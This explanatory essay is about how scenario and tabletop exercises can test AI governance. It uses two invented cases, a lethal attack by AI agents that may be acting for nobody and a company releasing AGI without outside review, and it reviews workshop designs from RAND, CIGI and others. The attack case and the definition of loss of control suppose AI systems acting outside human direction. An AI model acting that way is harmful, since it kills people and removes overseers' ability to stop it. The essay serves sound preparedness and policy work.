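# Scenario exercises for AI governance: testing policy on a mass-casualty AI incident and on a company that deploys AGI alone

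## What a scenario exercise is, and the two test cases

In a scenario exercise, people respond to a crisis that the organisers have invented. The participants may be ministers, company managers, doctors or soldiers. They hear what has happened, usually take on roles, and decide what to do next. Afterwards they review their decisions with the organisers and look for gaps in the law, the plans or the equipment.

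Armed forces have used the method longest. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017), it took its modern form in Prussia in the 1820s, when two officers, the father and son von Reiswitz, wrote rules for playing out a battle. In 1905, Major General J. M. Grierson spent five months playing through a war between Germany and France, and the exercise exposed a problem with British plans. The Admiralty expected to carry the British army across the Channel in seven days with 42 ships. In Grierson's game, only 22 ships were running by the tenth day and the whole crossing took 34 days, by which time the Germans had won. British planners then reworked their mobilisation. Civil authorities now use exercises routinely. Between 2016 and late 2023, the WHO, the United Nations health agency, supported 150 of them in its member states.

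Researchers have since built exercises about artificial intelligence. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew on 43 plays of one game, *Intelligence Rising*, over four years. Rich Girven of RAND, an American research organisation, reported 52 sessions in one year, covering nine invented crises. How much a government can learn about AI policy from such sessions varies, partly because "exercise" covers several quite different activities.

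### The tabletop exercise and its neighbours

A tabletop exercise is a facilitated discussion in which people in assigned roles respond to an invented crisis without moving real equipment or personnel. Many British agencies use it more than any other format because it is comparatively cheap and quick to prepare, according to the Cabinet Office's *Exercising Best Practice Guidance* (2024). *Exercise Descriptions*, a training page from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), distinguishes a basic version from an advanced one. In the basic version, the emergency stays as the facilitator first described it, and the group works through a list of problems. In the advanced version, new messages, which exercise planners call injects, arrive during play and change the situation.

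A wargame adds an opponent. In RAND's *How Can Gaming Help Test Your Theory?* (2016), wargaming researcher Yuna Huh Wong proposes testing whether at least two opposing sides have an equal chance to affect the outcome through their decisions. The more an event consists of one side reviewing its own procedures, the closer she considers it to planning. She also asks how much of the time participants speak in role rather than comment from their own expertise. She recalls a State Department official who played a foreign government and became flushed and loud over what the Americans were doing to "our country". If hardly anyone speaks in role, the event is in effect an expert panel.

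In practice the line is less firm than Wong's test suggests. Analysts at the UK Government's defence wargaming hub use formats ranging from facilitated discussion through tabletop exercises to full adversarial wargames. RAND's AI exercises fall towards the middle of that range or nearer to facilitated discussion. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes sessions in which all the participants advise the same American president, and an expert briefs them at the start of each round on what has happened in the outside world. By Wong's test these sessions are closer to planning than to gaming, although RAND staff also call them games.

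A drill uses real equipment and procedures. In FEMA's terms, it checks one function in one organisation, such as evacuating a building, while a full-scale exercise involves many agencies and may send people and vehicles to the scene. In a tabletop exercise, a transport official can say that she would order every driverless taxi in the city to stop, but only a drill would show whether the order reaches the cars and how long they take to stop. Organisers can also combine the formats. *Developing and Delivering Exercises* (Gunns and Leigh, 2016) describes an exercise on an accident at an English nuclear power station in which site staff carried out real procedures on the ground while local commanders responded from their control rooms.

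In a scenario exercise, participants take an event as given and work out what people would do about it, whereas a forecast estimates how likely the event is. A crisis that few people expect can therefore still make a good exercise. Girven describes the aim as "not prediction but preparedness", and researchers at the Hoover Institution, a policy institute at Stanford, hold that wargames can explain how an outcome came about but cannot predict what will happen. Players who try a war in enough ways will cover most of what later happens, but they will also cover much that never does, and nobody can tell beforehand which games will prove accurate. Enthusiasts sometimes claim more for wargames. The Ministry of Defence's handbook quotes Admiral Nimitz, who told the US Naval War College in 1950 that its games had covered everything in the war with Japan except the kamikaze attacks, but Nimitz also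 mentioned how many people had played that war and in how many different ways.

Some scenario studies are meant only to be read. Like exercises, they describe an invented future, often in more detail than a two-hour session has room for, but the author has chosen every move in advance. In an exercise, participants have to say for themselves what a president would do, rather than read what the author thinks, and whoever is playing the Treasury can object.

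The phrase "scenario immersion workshop" has no standard definition, and organisers of similar events use different names. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call theirs a "scenario exploration exercise". The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, writes of "immersive crisis scenarios" in *Responding to the Unknown*. Georgia Tech ran an "immersive half-day workshop" in which its faculty played governments and AI companies. Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios*, report on a "scenarios workshop" that a Canadian think tank held with the government's Privy Council Office. Here a scenario immersion workshop means a session that places participants in a detailed scenario, has them make decisions in role and then reviews those decisions. Most such sessions are tabletop exercises. FEMA, by contrast, uses "workshop" to mean a meeting held to produce a document,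 such as an emergency plan.

### AGI, frontier developers and loss of control

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks, but there is no settled definition. Smith and colleagues mention one approach that requires an AI to perform every intellectual task a human can, at least as well as a human, and another based on how fast the system could go on to reach superhuman ability. A system might meet one definition and not the other, so a company that chooses its own definition also has some choice about when it can announce that it has built AGI.

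A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable AI models of its time. The term is relative, so a company can lose the status if other companies' models improve and its own do not. Frontier developers usually train and test a model before anyone outside the company has seen it, so officials depend on them for most information about it.

Loss of control is a situation in which an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot readily stop it. It differs from a malfunction, in which a program misbehaves until its operator switches it off, and from misuse, in which a criminal directs a program to do damage. In the first hours of a crisis, an outside observer may be unable to tell the three apart. Smith and colleagues concede that it is unclear what form a loss of control would take, but they built an exercise around it because the potential harm is so large.

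### Two constructed cases

The attack case and the deployment case are invented for illustration. The attack case takes its outline from RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, in which a cyberattack of unknown origin kills 26 people in Los Angeles.

**The attack case.** On a weekday morning, driverless cars and delivery vans in a large city begin to drive into traffic and pedestrians. Within an hour the water utility can no longer operate its pumps, and several districts lose power. By evening about forty people are dead. Engineers at the vehicle companies find that AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions, sent the commands. Nobody knows who is responsible. A foreign government may have launched the agents, or a terrorist group, or a criminal who has since lost track of them. They may also be acting for nobody. Other countries report similar but smaller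 incidents. Ministers have to decide that night what to shut down and whether to accuse anyone.

**The deployment case.** At 5 p.m. on a Friday, a frontier developer announces that its newest system meets the company's own definition of AGI and will be available to customers at 9 a.m. on Monday. The company publishes a summary of its safety tests, all run by its own staff. No government has consented to the release, and no outside body has examined the system. Nobody has been harmed. Officials have 64 hours to decide whether to try to stop the release and on what authority.

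The attack case tests how participants respond to harm already done when they are unsure of its cause. With forty people dead, most people would agree that the state should act but disagree about how, because a response that suits an attack by a foreign state may be useless or harmful against software that no one controls. Waiting for certainty is also risky, since more attacks may follow. Participants can look for steps worth taking whatever the cause is, and observers can note whether the group settles on a culprit before the evidence supports it.

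The deployment case tests whether officials have the authority to act before any harm occurs, based on a claim that only the company can check. If the system is as capable as the company says, officials may act too late. If the claim is mostly marketing, officials who block the release will have stopped an ordinary product because of a press statement. The company has the best evidence, but it also has the most to gain from going ahead. A similar difficulty arose in the sessions behind RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, where reliance on the developer's own account left the government side unable to judge the level of risk with confidence.

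The two cases are a useful pair because a government could do well in one and badly in the other. On the night of the attack, ministers need skilled investigators and a practised emergency committee. But these don't give anyone the power to postpone a product launch, or provide an engineer who can examine an unfamiliar model by Sunday. Conversely, a right to inspect new models would do little to identify a foreign attacker who used an old one. The pair leaves out harms that build up slowly, such as a gradual loss of jobs, because no one has to decide how to respond to them in a single night or weekend.

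### Training people, testing a plan, finding out what is unknown

An organiser may run an exercise to train people, to test a plan, or to find out what nobody has yet thought of. The WHO similarly describes participants who "explore, practice, and/or evaluate" their capabilities. Older UK Government guidance on business continuity lists validation, training and testing, but not exploration. The Ministry of Defence separates "learning" games from "discovery" games and cites Francis McHugh, who wrote for the US Naval War College in 1966 that a game works better when its designers focus on one main objective. The purpose matters just as much when reading the results, because evidence that an exercise served one purpose does not show that it served another.

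Training gives people practice in roles they may have to fill. If they later performed better than similar people who had no practice, that would be good evidence that the training worked. It would not show that the plan was good, because people can learn to carry out a bad plan well.

An organiser can test a plan only if one exists and the participants know it. Gunns and Leigh, writing for the UK's Emergency Planning College, make training people before exercising the plan their leading principle. If untrained participants fail, nobody can tell whether the fault lay with them or with the plan. FEMA and the Emergency Planning College both hold that exercises can "validate" plans, but Wong advises that a wargame is probably the wrong tool for validating something.

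An exercise can give stronger evidence that a plan fails than that it works, which narrows the dispute. One game was enough to show that the Admiralty's shipping estimate was wrong, because the ships were either available or not. A plan that succeeds in an exercise has worked once, in one scenario, with one group of people, and Wong points out that the same players may reach a different result if they replay the game. The Cabinet Office tells organisers that if the plan looks perfect, they probably wasted the chance to exercise something else.

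Discovery is the purpose with the loosest standard of success. To explain why exercises are useful for it, Wong quotes Thomas Schelling, the economist who helped to develop nuclear crisis games for the Kennedy administration, who said that no analyst, however rigorous, can "draw up a list of things that would never occur to him". Other people, playing their parts in an unfamiliar situation, may think of some of these things. Their list will still be incomplete, because each decision steers the group towards some problems and away from others, and it cannot show how often any of those problems would arise.

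RAND's AI exercises are mainly discovery exercises. Smith and colleagues wanted to learn which issues participants struggled with, which capabilities they wished they had, and which playbooks (plans written in advance that set out who does what) were needed. The participants needed no preparation, and they remarked that the United States had no worked-out plan for such an attack, so they had little to test. About two thirds of them were research analysts, and the rest were current or former officials. Their request for faster ways to trace the attacker shows what they expected the government to lack in such a crisis, but it is not evidence that they would now handle a real attack better or that faster tracing would save lives.

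## The argument for concrete, contestable scenarios over abstract principles

Officials who have agreed only on principles may not yet know whether they agree on what to do. A government could prepare for the attack case and the deployment case by agreeing on principles with its allies and with the AI companies, publishing them, and expecting everyone to apply them when the time came. Many organisations have written such principles, most of them since 2016. The argument for working through a scenario as well has three premises. People can endorse a principle and still disagree about almost every application of it. Having to decide on specific facts exposes that disagreement. And it does less harm to discover the disagreement before a crisis than during one.

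### Agreement on wording

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 documents that set out ethical principles for AI. Transparency appeared in 73 of them and fairness or justice in 68, though no principle appeared in all. The same word often covered different demands. Under transparency, some documents called for companies to publish source code, while others called for them to disclose a system's limitations or the money invested in it. Some demands also conflicted. Larger and more varied datasets might make a system less biased, but giving people control over their data lets them refuse to supply it. The survey ended in April 2019 and covered only documents, so it shows that the wording left room for disagreement, but not how often organisations have disagreed over it.

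Many organisations also commit in their charters to keeping AI under human direction and control, according to *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), a paper on how companies can audit their own systems. Few people would object to that commitment, which may be partly why it is so common.

Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, explains why such agreement may be worth little. Words like "fairness" and "dignity" are essentially contested concepts, meaning that people can sincerely and reasonably understand them in conflicting ways that lead to different requirements. He holds that these differences appear only when somebody translates the principle into practice and tests it. Medicine also works from vague principles, but doctors share the aim of protecting the patient's health and can draw on a long record of earlier cases. Ethics committees settle difficult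 cases, and a licensing board can end a doctor's career. AI developers have no comparable shared aim or history, and they face much weaker sanctions.

A scenario exercise can help with only part of this problem. It can show officials and managers that they understand a principle differently, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to follow it. A company may understand a principle well and still ignore it because doing so has few consequences. Mittelstadt cites a study in which the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body, had little effect on the decisions of software engineers and students. He also cites a review which found that codes change behaviour only where organisations build them into their culture and enforce them.

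### One principle, two orders

Suppose two ministers have signed a declaration that AI must remain under human control. In the deployment case, each drafts an order to the company on Friday evening. According to the company's safety summary, its engineers can shut the new system down at any time.

The interior minister takes human control to mean that the public, acting through its government, decides whether a system like this goes into use. A handful of directors have made that decision alone, and it makes no difference to her that they are human. Her order forbids Monday's release and requires the company to keep the system in-house until outside examiners report.

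The technology minister takes human control to mean that identifiable people can direct the system, watch what it does and switch it off. The company's engineers say they can do all three. He also thinks keeping AGI inside one company would leave very few people in control of it. He orders the company to go ahead at 9 a.m. on Monday, keep engineers on duty who can shut the system down, and report any serious fault to the government within an hour.

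The company cannot obey both orders. Each minister can defend his or her order as following from the declaration, so rereading the declaration will not help. Writing "meaningful human control" instead would not have helped either, because each minister thinks that his or her own order makes control meaningful. A sentence such as "no company may release AGI without the consent of its government" would resolve the conflict, but the technology minister would not have signed it.

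A careful lawyer might have noticed this ambiguity and a dozen others just by reading the declaration, but the signatories could have left them all for later. The scenario adds a deadline and a company waiting for an answer, so the ministers cannot reply that it depends. They also learn which of the ambiguities matter for this decision.

### When people agree on the case instead

The two ministers agreed on a principle but disagreed about a case. People also agree about cases while disagreeing on principles, and the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks that courts depend on this. Sunstein (1994), in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, calls an agreement "incompletely theorized" when people accept a conclusion without agreeing on all the reasoning that connects it to a general theory. They may agree on a principle, such as that murder is wrong, but disagree about abortion. They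 may also agree on a particular result for different reasons. Three people can vote for the same law to protect an endangered species, one for the species' own sake, another because the ecosystem needs it, and a third because it may one day yield a medicine. Sunstein (1995), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, describes how people in legal disputes who disagree on an abstraction move to something more particular.

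When the United States Sentencing Commission wrote guidelines for judges, some people urged its seven members to rank crimes by how much punishment they deserved, and others wanted sentences that would deter crime. The members could not agree on a ranking, and they had no evidence linking small differences in sentences to the amount of crime. They gave up on a general theory and started from the average sentences judges had imposed.

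Another American commission, which Congress set up in the 1970s, had to decide when scientists could do research on people, including children and prisoners. Its eleven members included scientists, lawyers and theologians. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who worked on its staff, saw them agree "even about quite detailed recommendations" (quoted by the National Academies, the American scientific advisory bodies), though they did not agree on the principles behind them. *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988), by Jonsen and Toulmin, defends casuistry, or moral reasoning from case to case. In their view, people understand right and wrong mainly by recognising clear examples, such as an obvious act of cruelty.

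These examples are consistent with the premise that people can share a principle and disagree about how to apply it, but they show that a concrete case will not always produce disagreement. The ministers might both sign an order postponing the release for 72 hours, she because the public has not consented and he because he wants a government engineer to test the off switch. Three years of discussing what human control means might not have led them to agree on that order. If so, the argument for scenarios is somewhat stronger, because whether officials agree on principles is a poor guide to whether they will agree on a decision, and they have to work through a case to find out.

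Scenario exercises may produce less convergence on AI, however. The Sentencing Commission could draw on thousands of past sentences, and judges compare a new case with decided ones, but no government has a record of earlier AGI releases. People can also converge on a wrong answer. Sunstein warns that the commission may have built the ignorance or prejudice of earlier judges into its guidelines, and ministers who agree quickly in an exercise may have all missed the same problem.

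### The cost of finding out late

Disagreement is harmful in a crisis mainly because it takes time to resolve. The ministers in the deployment case have 64 hours, and nobody examines the system while they debate the meaning of "control". In the attack case, more people may die while they argue. Before a crisis, ministers can consult lawyers and other governments, and change their minds without embarrassment.

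Finding out early also has a drawback, because vague wording often makes an agreement possible. Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, considers agreement on abstractions crucial to making constitutions. He also points out that American legislators could create large regulatory agencies partly because they settled for requiring "feasible" or "reasonable" rules and left others to work out what those words meant. If the two ministers had discovered their differences while negotiating the declaration, there might have been no declaration. Officials can reduce this risk by holding the exercise privately after they have signed, but they may then prefer not to reopen the text.

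Early discovery is also of limited use if nobody will act on it. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, published in March by the British policy institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that binding international rules on AI may become possible only after a crisis. The United States hosts many of the leading companies and sees no reason to constrain them by treaty when it could regulate them at home. China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. International bodies have little enforcement power, companies hold most of the evidence, and governments increasingly disagree about whose evidence to trust. A crisis could break the deadlock by making inaction worse than cooperation and by weakening those who would normally block a deal.

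History gives this argument mixed support. After the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident, states adopted binding safety conventions that Cold War tensions had delayed. After the 2007–08 financial crisis, governments created the Financial Stability Board to monitor the global financial system and agreed on stricter capital requirements for banks, known as Basel III. Wilkinson and colleagues credit this response to four circumstances: banks failed in all the major economies at once, experts understood how the trouble was spreading, suitable institutions already existed, and central banks and finance ministries could act fast. Poorer countries had little say in the result, and Basel III is legally binding only where national authorities adopt it.

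The other two crises did less for international rules. In May 2017, WannaCry, a program that locks a computer's files and demands a ransom, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. Britain centralised its response to cyber crises afterwards, but little changed internationally because no institution had jurisdiction. Wilkinson and colleagues say the attack helped clarify which targets states consider off-limits, although they note that a group of UN experts had developed the relevant norms by 2015. COVID-19 killed more than seven million people by the official count. Governments quarrelled over its origin, the public came to see scientific advisers as partisan, and the WHO could not compel anyone. The pandemic agreement that followed contains no binding commitment on fair access to vaccines.

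Wilkinson and colleagues do not want a crisis, and they concede that past crises "have not reliably produced good governance". But they claim that crises often produce governance of some kind, and that its quality depends on what people have prepared. They chose their main cases to illustrate different kinds of response, so the cases cannot show how often a crisis leads to rules. They also did not look systematically for rules adopted without a crisis. One of their own examples may be such a case. American negotiators had drafted an amendment restricting hydrofluorocarbons, a group of industrial gases, years before other states were ready to adopt it in 2016, and Wilkinson and colleagues name no disaster that changed those states' minds.

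By the paper's criteria, neither constructed case offers a good opening for international rules. In the attack case, nobody knows who is responsible, so governments can blame one another as they did over COVID-19. In the deployment case, the company has harmed no one, and there is no shock to overcome resistance. Officials would still have to act in both cases. If Wilkinson and colleagues are right, an exercise held now is unlikely to lead to a treaty, but it could improve the drafts that governments keep ready for a crisis. Among other things, they propose emergency powers that take effect automatically under conditions defined in advance, subject to court review. If one of those conditions is "when an AI system is no longer under human control", the two ministers will have the same argument again.

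The paper also recommends tabletop exercises, partly so that leaders can practise explaining a crisis to the public. It bases this recommendation on interviews and earlier literature, and offers no measurements of whether the exercises work.

### What makes a scenario contestable

The description of the deployment case doesn't specify whether customers who get access on Monday will use the system on the company's servers or download a copy, which could decide the ministers' dispute. The company can withdraw the system on Tuesday if it stays on those servers, but no one can get back every copy once customers have downloaded them. The technology minister, who cares about the off switch, might then want to stop the release as well.

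In a contestable scenario, the author states the assumptions openly so that participants can dispute and change them. The organisers give participants a list of what the scenario takes for granted, and participants have a recognised right to challenge anything on it. The organisers also prepare variants of the scenario, each of which changes only one assumption.

| Assumption in the deployment case | Variant | What a different order would suggest |
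|---|---|---|
| The system runs only on the company's servers | Customers download their own copies | The minister cares whether the government can undo the release |
| No outside body has examined the system | A public institute has tested it for two weeks and found no serious fault | The minister wanted evidence more than a say in the decision |
| No rival is close to AGI | A foreign company will release a similar system on Wednesday | The minister had assumed that a delay would cost little |
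| The company will obey a lawful order | The company says that it will release the system regardless | The minister was relying on the company's goodwill |

Changing one assumption at a time helps to separate disagreements about facts from disagreements about values. Suppose the interior minister still forbids the release after the public institute has found no serious fault. She is then insisting on consent, and further testing will not resolve her disagreement with her colleague. The comparison is less reliable than a laboratory experiment because a group that plays a second variant remembers the first, so organisers need to ask the ministers for their reasons as well as their orders.

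Participants should be able to challenge the scenario, within limits. An engineer who finds it technically absurd but can't say so may play along without conviction and dismiss the findings afterwards. But a participant who wants to avoid a decision can spend the whole session arguing that AGI is impossible. One solution is to hear challenges before play begins and again at the end. During play, the facilitator notes any new objection and asks the group to carry on.

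### Objections to reasoning from scenarios

Officials may learn little about other crises from the ministers' disagreement over one invented weekend. In the attack case, the ministers might agree at once, since no one may be directing the agents and both would want them switched off. One exercise can expose a gap in a principle, as it can in a plan, but it cannot show which rule would work best in general. A rule designed for a sudden weekend launch might be useless when a company improves its system a little every month. Officials who want a general rule need several scenarios with different causes, speeds and kinds of harm. Even then, the scenarios are a hand-picked sample, and a vivid story may make an event seem more likely than it is, an effect psychologists have studied in experiments.

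A scenario's author also has a lot of power over what participants discuss. An author who favours emergency powers can set the announcement on a Friday evening, make the company uncooperative and leave out the courts. One who opposes regulation can add a foreign rival two days behind the company. Critics of Dark Winter, a 2001 exercise about a smallpox attack, disputed its assumption about how fast the disease would spread. Stating assumptions and providing variants partly helps, because participants can see some of these choices and ask for others. They are less likely to notice what the author never thought to include, or to ask whether some other problem matters more than a sudden release. Having people with opposing interests write scenarios for one another also helps.

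Authors influence principles as well as scenarios, so governments would not escape that influence by going back to principles. This does not make a slanted scenario acceptable. Private companies wrote 19 of the 84 documents that Jobin and colleagues collected, more than any other kind of organisation. The United States and Britain together produced over a third, while no African or South American country had issued a document of its own. Mittelstadt reports the criticism that industry bodies publish principles to delay regulation.

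The objection that participants need principles to judge what they have done is harder to answer. In an invented crisis, the facilitator can decide that Monday passes quietly or that it ends in disaster, so the ending does not prove either minister right. Casuists would compare the release with clearer cases. The interior minister might point out that a drug company cannot sell a new medicine until a regulator approves it. The technology minister might reply that software companies release new products every week without asking anybody. To choose between these comparisons, the ministers have to say which similarities matter, and that requires something more general than a case. Beauchamp, who wrote a standard work on the principles of medical ethics with James Childress, treats principles as a starting point and accepts that they have limits.

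This objection defeats any proposal to replace principles with scenarios, but not a proposal to use both. According to Mittelstadt, medical institutions already use both, adjusting general principles and particular judgments until they fit together. He wants AI ethics to add case studies to its general guidance, although he means studies of systems in use, not invented crises. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* proposes that companies audit a system against their declared principles before releasing it. In the deployment case, such an audit would find that the system is under human control on the technology minister's reading but not on the interior minister's. The auditors would need to know which reading to apply. The ministers could use the exercise to settle this by writing a narrower principle, for example one that specifies who must consent before a company releases a system it cannot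 recall.

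## How a workshop is designed and run

Before running the deployment case with the two ministers, organisers have to decide what they want to learn from the session, whom to invite, what to tell the participants and who will act on the results. Organisers have made these choices very differently. RAND runs a two-hour crisis meeting, participants in a Canadian workshop spent a full day comparing possible futures, and the Australian government offers organisations a one-hour exercise.

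### RAND's Day After format

RAND's Day After AGI exercises have 10 to 16 players, who do not have to prepare. In the runs that Smith and colleagues describe, the players played members of the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the American president on national security, and a facilitator chaired the meeting as National Security Advisor. Smith and colleagues asked only for light role-play, so whoever played the Treasury secretary spoke for the Treasury's interests but did not have to imitate any real secretary. The crisis is set 12 to 18 months in the future, and players assume that technology and world politics have otherwise changed little.

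RAND writes both turns in advance. In turn 1, after the expert's briefing, the group discusses its goals, considers courses of action drawn up by its imaginary staff, and agrees on a recommendation to the president. By turn 2 (a week later in the Robot Insurgency scenario), the crisis has usually worsened or taken an unexpected direction, and the group advises the president again. The facilitator then asks the players what they now think of their first decisions. In some runs, the players also backcast, working back from the crisis to what someone could have done earlier to prevent or soften it.

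A note-taker records the discussion. Analysts who watched the session then review the notes and sort their findings into key issues (the judgments on which decisions depended), capabilities and playbooks. After several runs of a scenario, they publish an after-action report on what the exercise showed and what should change. RAND kept the format light so that it could repeat a scenario with many groups. According to Girven, the series totaled more than 1,400 player hours in a year.

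Millot, Molander and Wilson (1993), in *"The Day After..." Study*, used this format at RAND to ask how the United States should respond if more countries acquired nuclear weapons. Groups of six to 12 players advised the president in three steps. In "The Day Of", the nuclear balance changed, for example because a country brandished a new weapon. In "The Day After", somebody had used a nuclear weapon. In "The Day Before", the players went back months or years and considered which policies would have made the crisis less likely or less damaging. Each step ended with a memo to the president.

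The AI version loosens two parts of this design. "The Day Before" is now a backcasting exercise that only some groups do, and the main record is a note-taker's account of the discussion instead of a memo from the players. Notes preserve more of the argument, including options the group dropped, but analysts have to decide what the players meant, whereas in a memo the group commits to wording its members have had a chance to correct.

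RAND also used the format for attacks on computer networks. In *Strategic Information Warfare*, Molander, Riddile and Wilson (1996) report six runs between January and June 1995, with officials and people from the telecommunications and information industries. They revised the exercise as they went, and thought the format suited a subject that was new and technical for most policymakers. Participants almost always seemed to become more worried about the problem during the exercises. They may have learned something about it, but several hours spent on an invented disaster could alarm people however unlikely the disaster is, so greater worry is weak evidence of learning.

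### A full day on five futures

On 26 March 2025, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI) and Canada's Privy Council Office held a one-day workshop in Ottawa to explore how AI might affect national security by 2030. The participants were about 30 security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives, and the organisers sent them a background paper beforehand.

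Cass-Beggs and da Mota built the futures from three uncertainties. AI might progress at any of five rates, people might or might not be able to control it, and the leading developers might be many, two or one. That gives 30 combinations, from which the workshop took five:

- AI stalls near its present ability but spreads through the economy.
- AI becomes very capable but stops short of AGI.
- Two or more rivals each control an artificial superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability.
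- A single company or government controls the only superintelligence.
- Nobody controls it.

Groups discussed the risks of each future and suggested policies. The exercise was closer to strategic planning than to a crisis meeting, and participants could recommend "international cooperation" without having to decide whom to contact right away. But comparing futures lets a group look for policies that would help in most of them. RAND can do this only by running several different scenarios and combining the results.

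The main conclusion was that governments must prepare for the full range of futures, including AGI or superintelligence within five years. Even the futures without AGI carry risks that countries may have to manage together. Cass-Beggs and da Mota divide the possible policies into "no regrets" measures, which would help in most futures, and "necessary bets", which matter mainly in one. The "no regrets" measures include monitoring AI incidents, protecting whistleblowers and keeping copies of essential knowledge offline, while the "necessary bets" include the ability to stop anyone from creating an uncontrollable superintelligence. They suggest starting on both now, because the cost is modest compared with what is at stake. They also recommend that nobody develop AGI until a legitimate process has judged the risk tolerable, a rule the company in the deployment case would have broken long before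 its announcement.

The workshop gives the main conclusion only limited support. The organisers deliberately favoured extreme futures because governments neglect them, and the participants had read about those futures before they arrived, so they were unlikely to conclude that governments could ignore them. The workshop also did not cover a company deploying AGI alone. Cass-Beggs and da Mota left out futures that stop at AGI because they expect superintelligence to follow almost immediately, so no group considered the short period when a company has AGI but not yet superintelligence.

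Two of the discussions differed mainly in whether the only superintelligence had an American or a Chinese owner. Participants saw possible benefits in American ownership, along with dangers such as a nuclear strike by a frightened adversary. No one named a benefit of Chinese ownership, and some called it "the worst thing that could possibly happen". Some of the difference may come from who took part, but several participants explained it by saying that the United States was Canada's ally.

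### An hour inside one organisation

*Test your scenario* (2026), from the Australian government's National AI Centre, is a guide for businesses and other organisations that want to run their own exercise. Three to five people, including the facilitator, spend 10 minutes on the introduction, 10 on a first discussion, 30 on injects (new developments in the scenario) and 10 on agreeing actions. The guide offers three scenarios: a chatbot that misleads customers, a recruitment tool that may discriminate, and a successful grant application, written with AI help, that contains false citations. Participants read the Centre's recommended AI practices beforehand but don't see the scenario until the day.

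Anyone in the organisation can be the facilitator. If a participant says "We would check the policy", the facilitator asks which policy, who owns it and where to find it. Similarly, if a minister says "We would use our emergency powers", the facilitator can ask which powers, because the statement is too vague to be a decision.

The players here would handle the real problem and can change the policy the following week, whereas most of RAND's players had no authority over the plans they found inadequate. However, the guide's advice to steer away from technical detail would be a mistake in the deployment case, where the decision may depend on whether the company can withdraw its system.

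### The question, the people and their roles

The organiser chooses the question first, because the right format depends on it. Millot and colleagues wanted to know which policies Washington's defence specialists would consider. They rejected a review of published work because it would have covered only people who publish, and long interviews because they would have taken too much time. They also decided against a questionnaire, because they couldn't draw a random sample and the percentages would have looked more precise than they were. Finally, they rejected a game in which one group played the new nuclear power. Each game might have developed differently, making strategies hard to compare, and the researchers would have been too busy running it to observe. The two-sided game would have been the better choice if they had wanted to know how an adversary would exploit American hesitation.

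Without a definite question, a workshop can produce lively discussion and long, unfocused notes. "How should government respond to AGI?" is too broad. For the deployment case, a better question is whether ministers can agree within 64 hours on an order to the company and name the law that supports it. An observer can answer that with yes or no.

The organiser has to weigh expertise against variety when choosing participants. RAND began with officials whose current or last office dealt with AI policy, added agencies that AGI might affect, and then invited people who had shown an interest or been recommended. This is a sensible way to find knowledgeable players, but it favours people who already take AGI seriously, and a real cabinet would include some who do not. Groups can also differ so much that their decisions are hard to compare. One Robot Insurgency group consisted of 11 current or former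 officials, while another had one official and 11 analysts, nine of them junior.

A group that lacks one kind of expertise can recommend something impossible. Batalis, Connors and colleagues (2026), in *Violet Teaming in Practice*, ran a workshop on AI for biosurveillance, the continuous monitoring of people and the environment for germs. They tried to give each group of four or five at least one expert in each of biosurveillance, the technology, security and policy. One proposal looked promising until the policy experts pointed out that the agency in the scenario had no authority to carry it out, and the group revised it. But discussions in the mixed groups sometimes went off topic or stayed general when people lacked shared background knowledge. Batalis and colleagues suggest addressing this with more reading or an introductory session. RAND asks for no preparation, which makes it easier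 to recruit busy officials, but its expert then has only a few minutes to explain the background.

Playing a role can help people think in ways they usually don't. Batalis and colleagues had each group choose a useful AI capability, then play attackers deciding whether to acquire it, and finally play officials who had to introduce it safely. The attackers concluded that the capability would complicate the design of a dangerous germ, although many experts worry about AI being used for this. They saw more promise in flooding the system with false alarms to hide a real attack. The organisers thought participants spoke more candidly about the dangers because they knew they would later have a chance to fix them, but this impression comes from a single pilot, with no other format to compare it with.

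Organisers can make roles too prescriptive. If the instructions tell the chief executive to refuse every request, the ministers learn only how the organiser expects a chief executive to behave. Roles work better when they give each player aims and some private information but leave the decisions open.

### The scenario and what happens during play

A scenario should state its assumptions precisely enough for everyone to imagine the same situation. For its AI scenarios, the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank, listed 25 factors and kept nine, defining each as a statement that is either true or false. For example, "One company is ahead" became "one developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors". CFG dropped factors that were mostly causes or consequences of others, such as job losses, which depend largely on how well AI can work without supervision. This helps an organiser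 who wants to change one assumption at a time, because two closely linked assumptions cannot be changed independently.

Nine true-or-false statements give 512 combinations. CFG discarded those that contradicted themselves or seemed implausible, and grouped the rest into about ten types. It also removed some that were plausible but less useful to policymakers, such as a world in which anyone can download powerful models and no large-scale misuse follows. This selection is reasonable for planning, but the resulting set is not evidence that open release always leads to disaster.

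How much detail to include in a scenario depends on its purpose. When Batalis and colleagues left details open, groups sometimes spent their time debating what to focus on, but these discussions also produced the most original ideas. An organiser who wants to discover problems can accept some lost time, but comparing several groups requires fixing more of the facts.

A good inject keeps the situation moving by changing what participants know or can do and forcing a decision. If it only adds drama, participants listen and carry on as before. If injects arrive every five minutes, participants think only about the latest one. The National AI Centre asks facilitators to use its injects as written. A facilitator who invents a new one to enliven a dull session gives that group a different scenario from the other groups.

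*Human-Centred Risk Mitigation for AI-Mediated Information Manipulation* (2026) proposes a sequence in which players first see an ambiguous sign of trouble, then receive messages that appear to confirm one explanation, and then come under pressure to react. At each stage, they write down how confident they are, what else might explain the events and what evidence would change their minds. In the attack case, observers could use this record to check whether players named a culprit too early.

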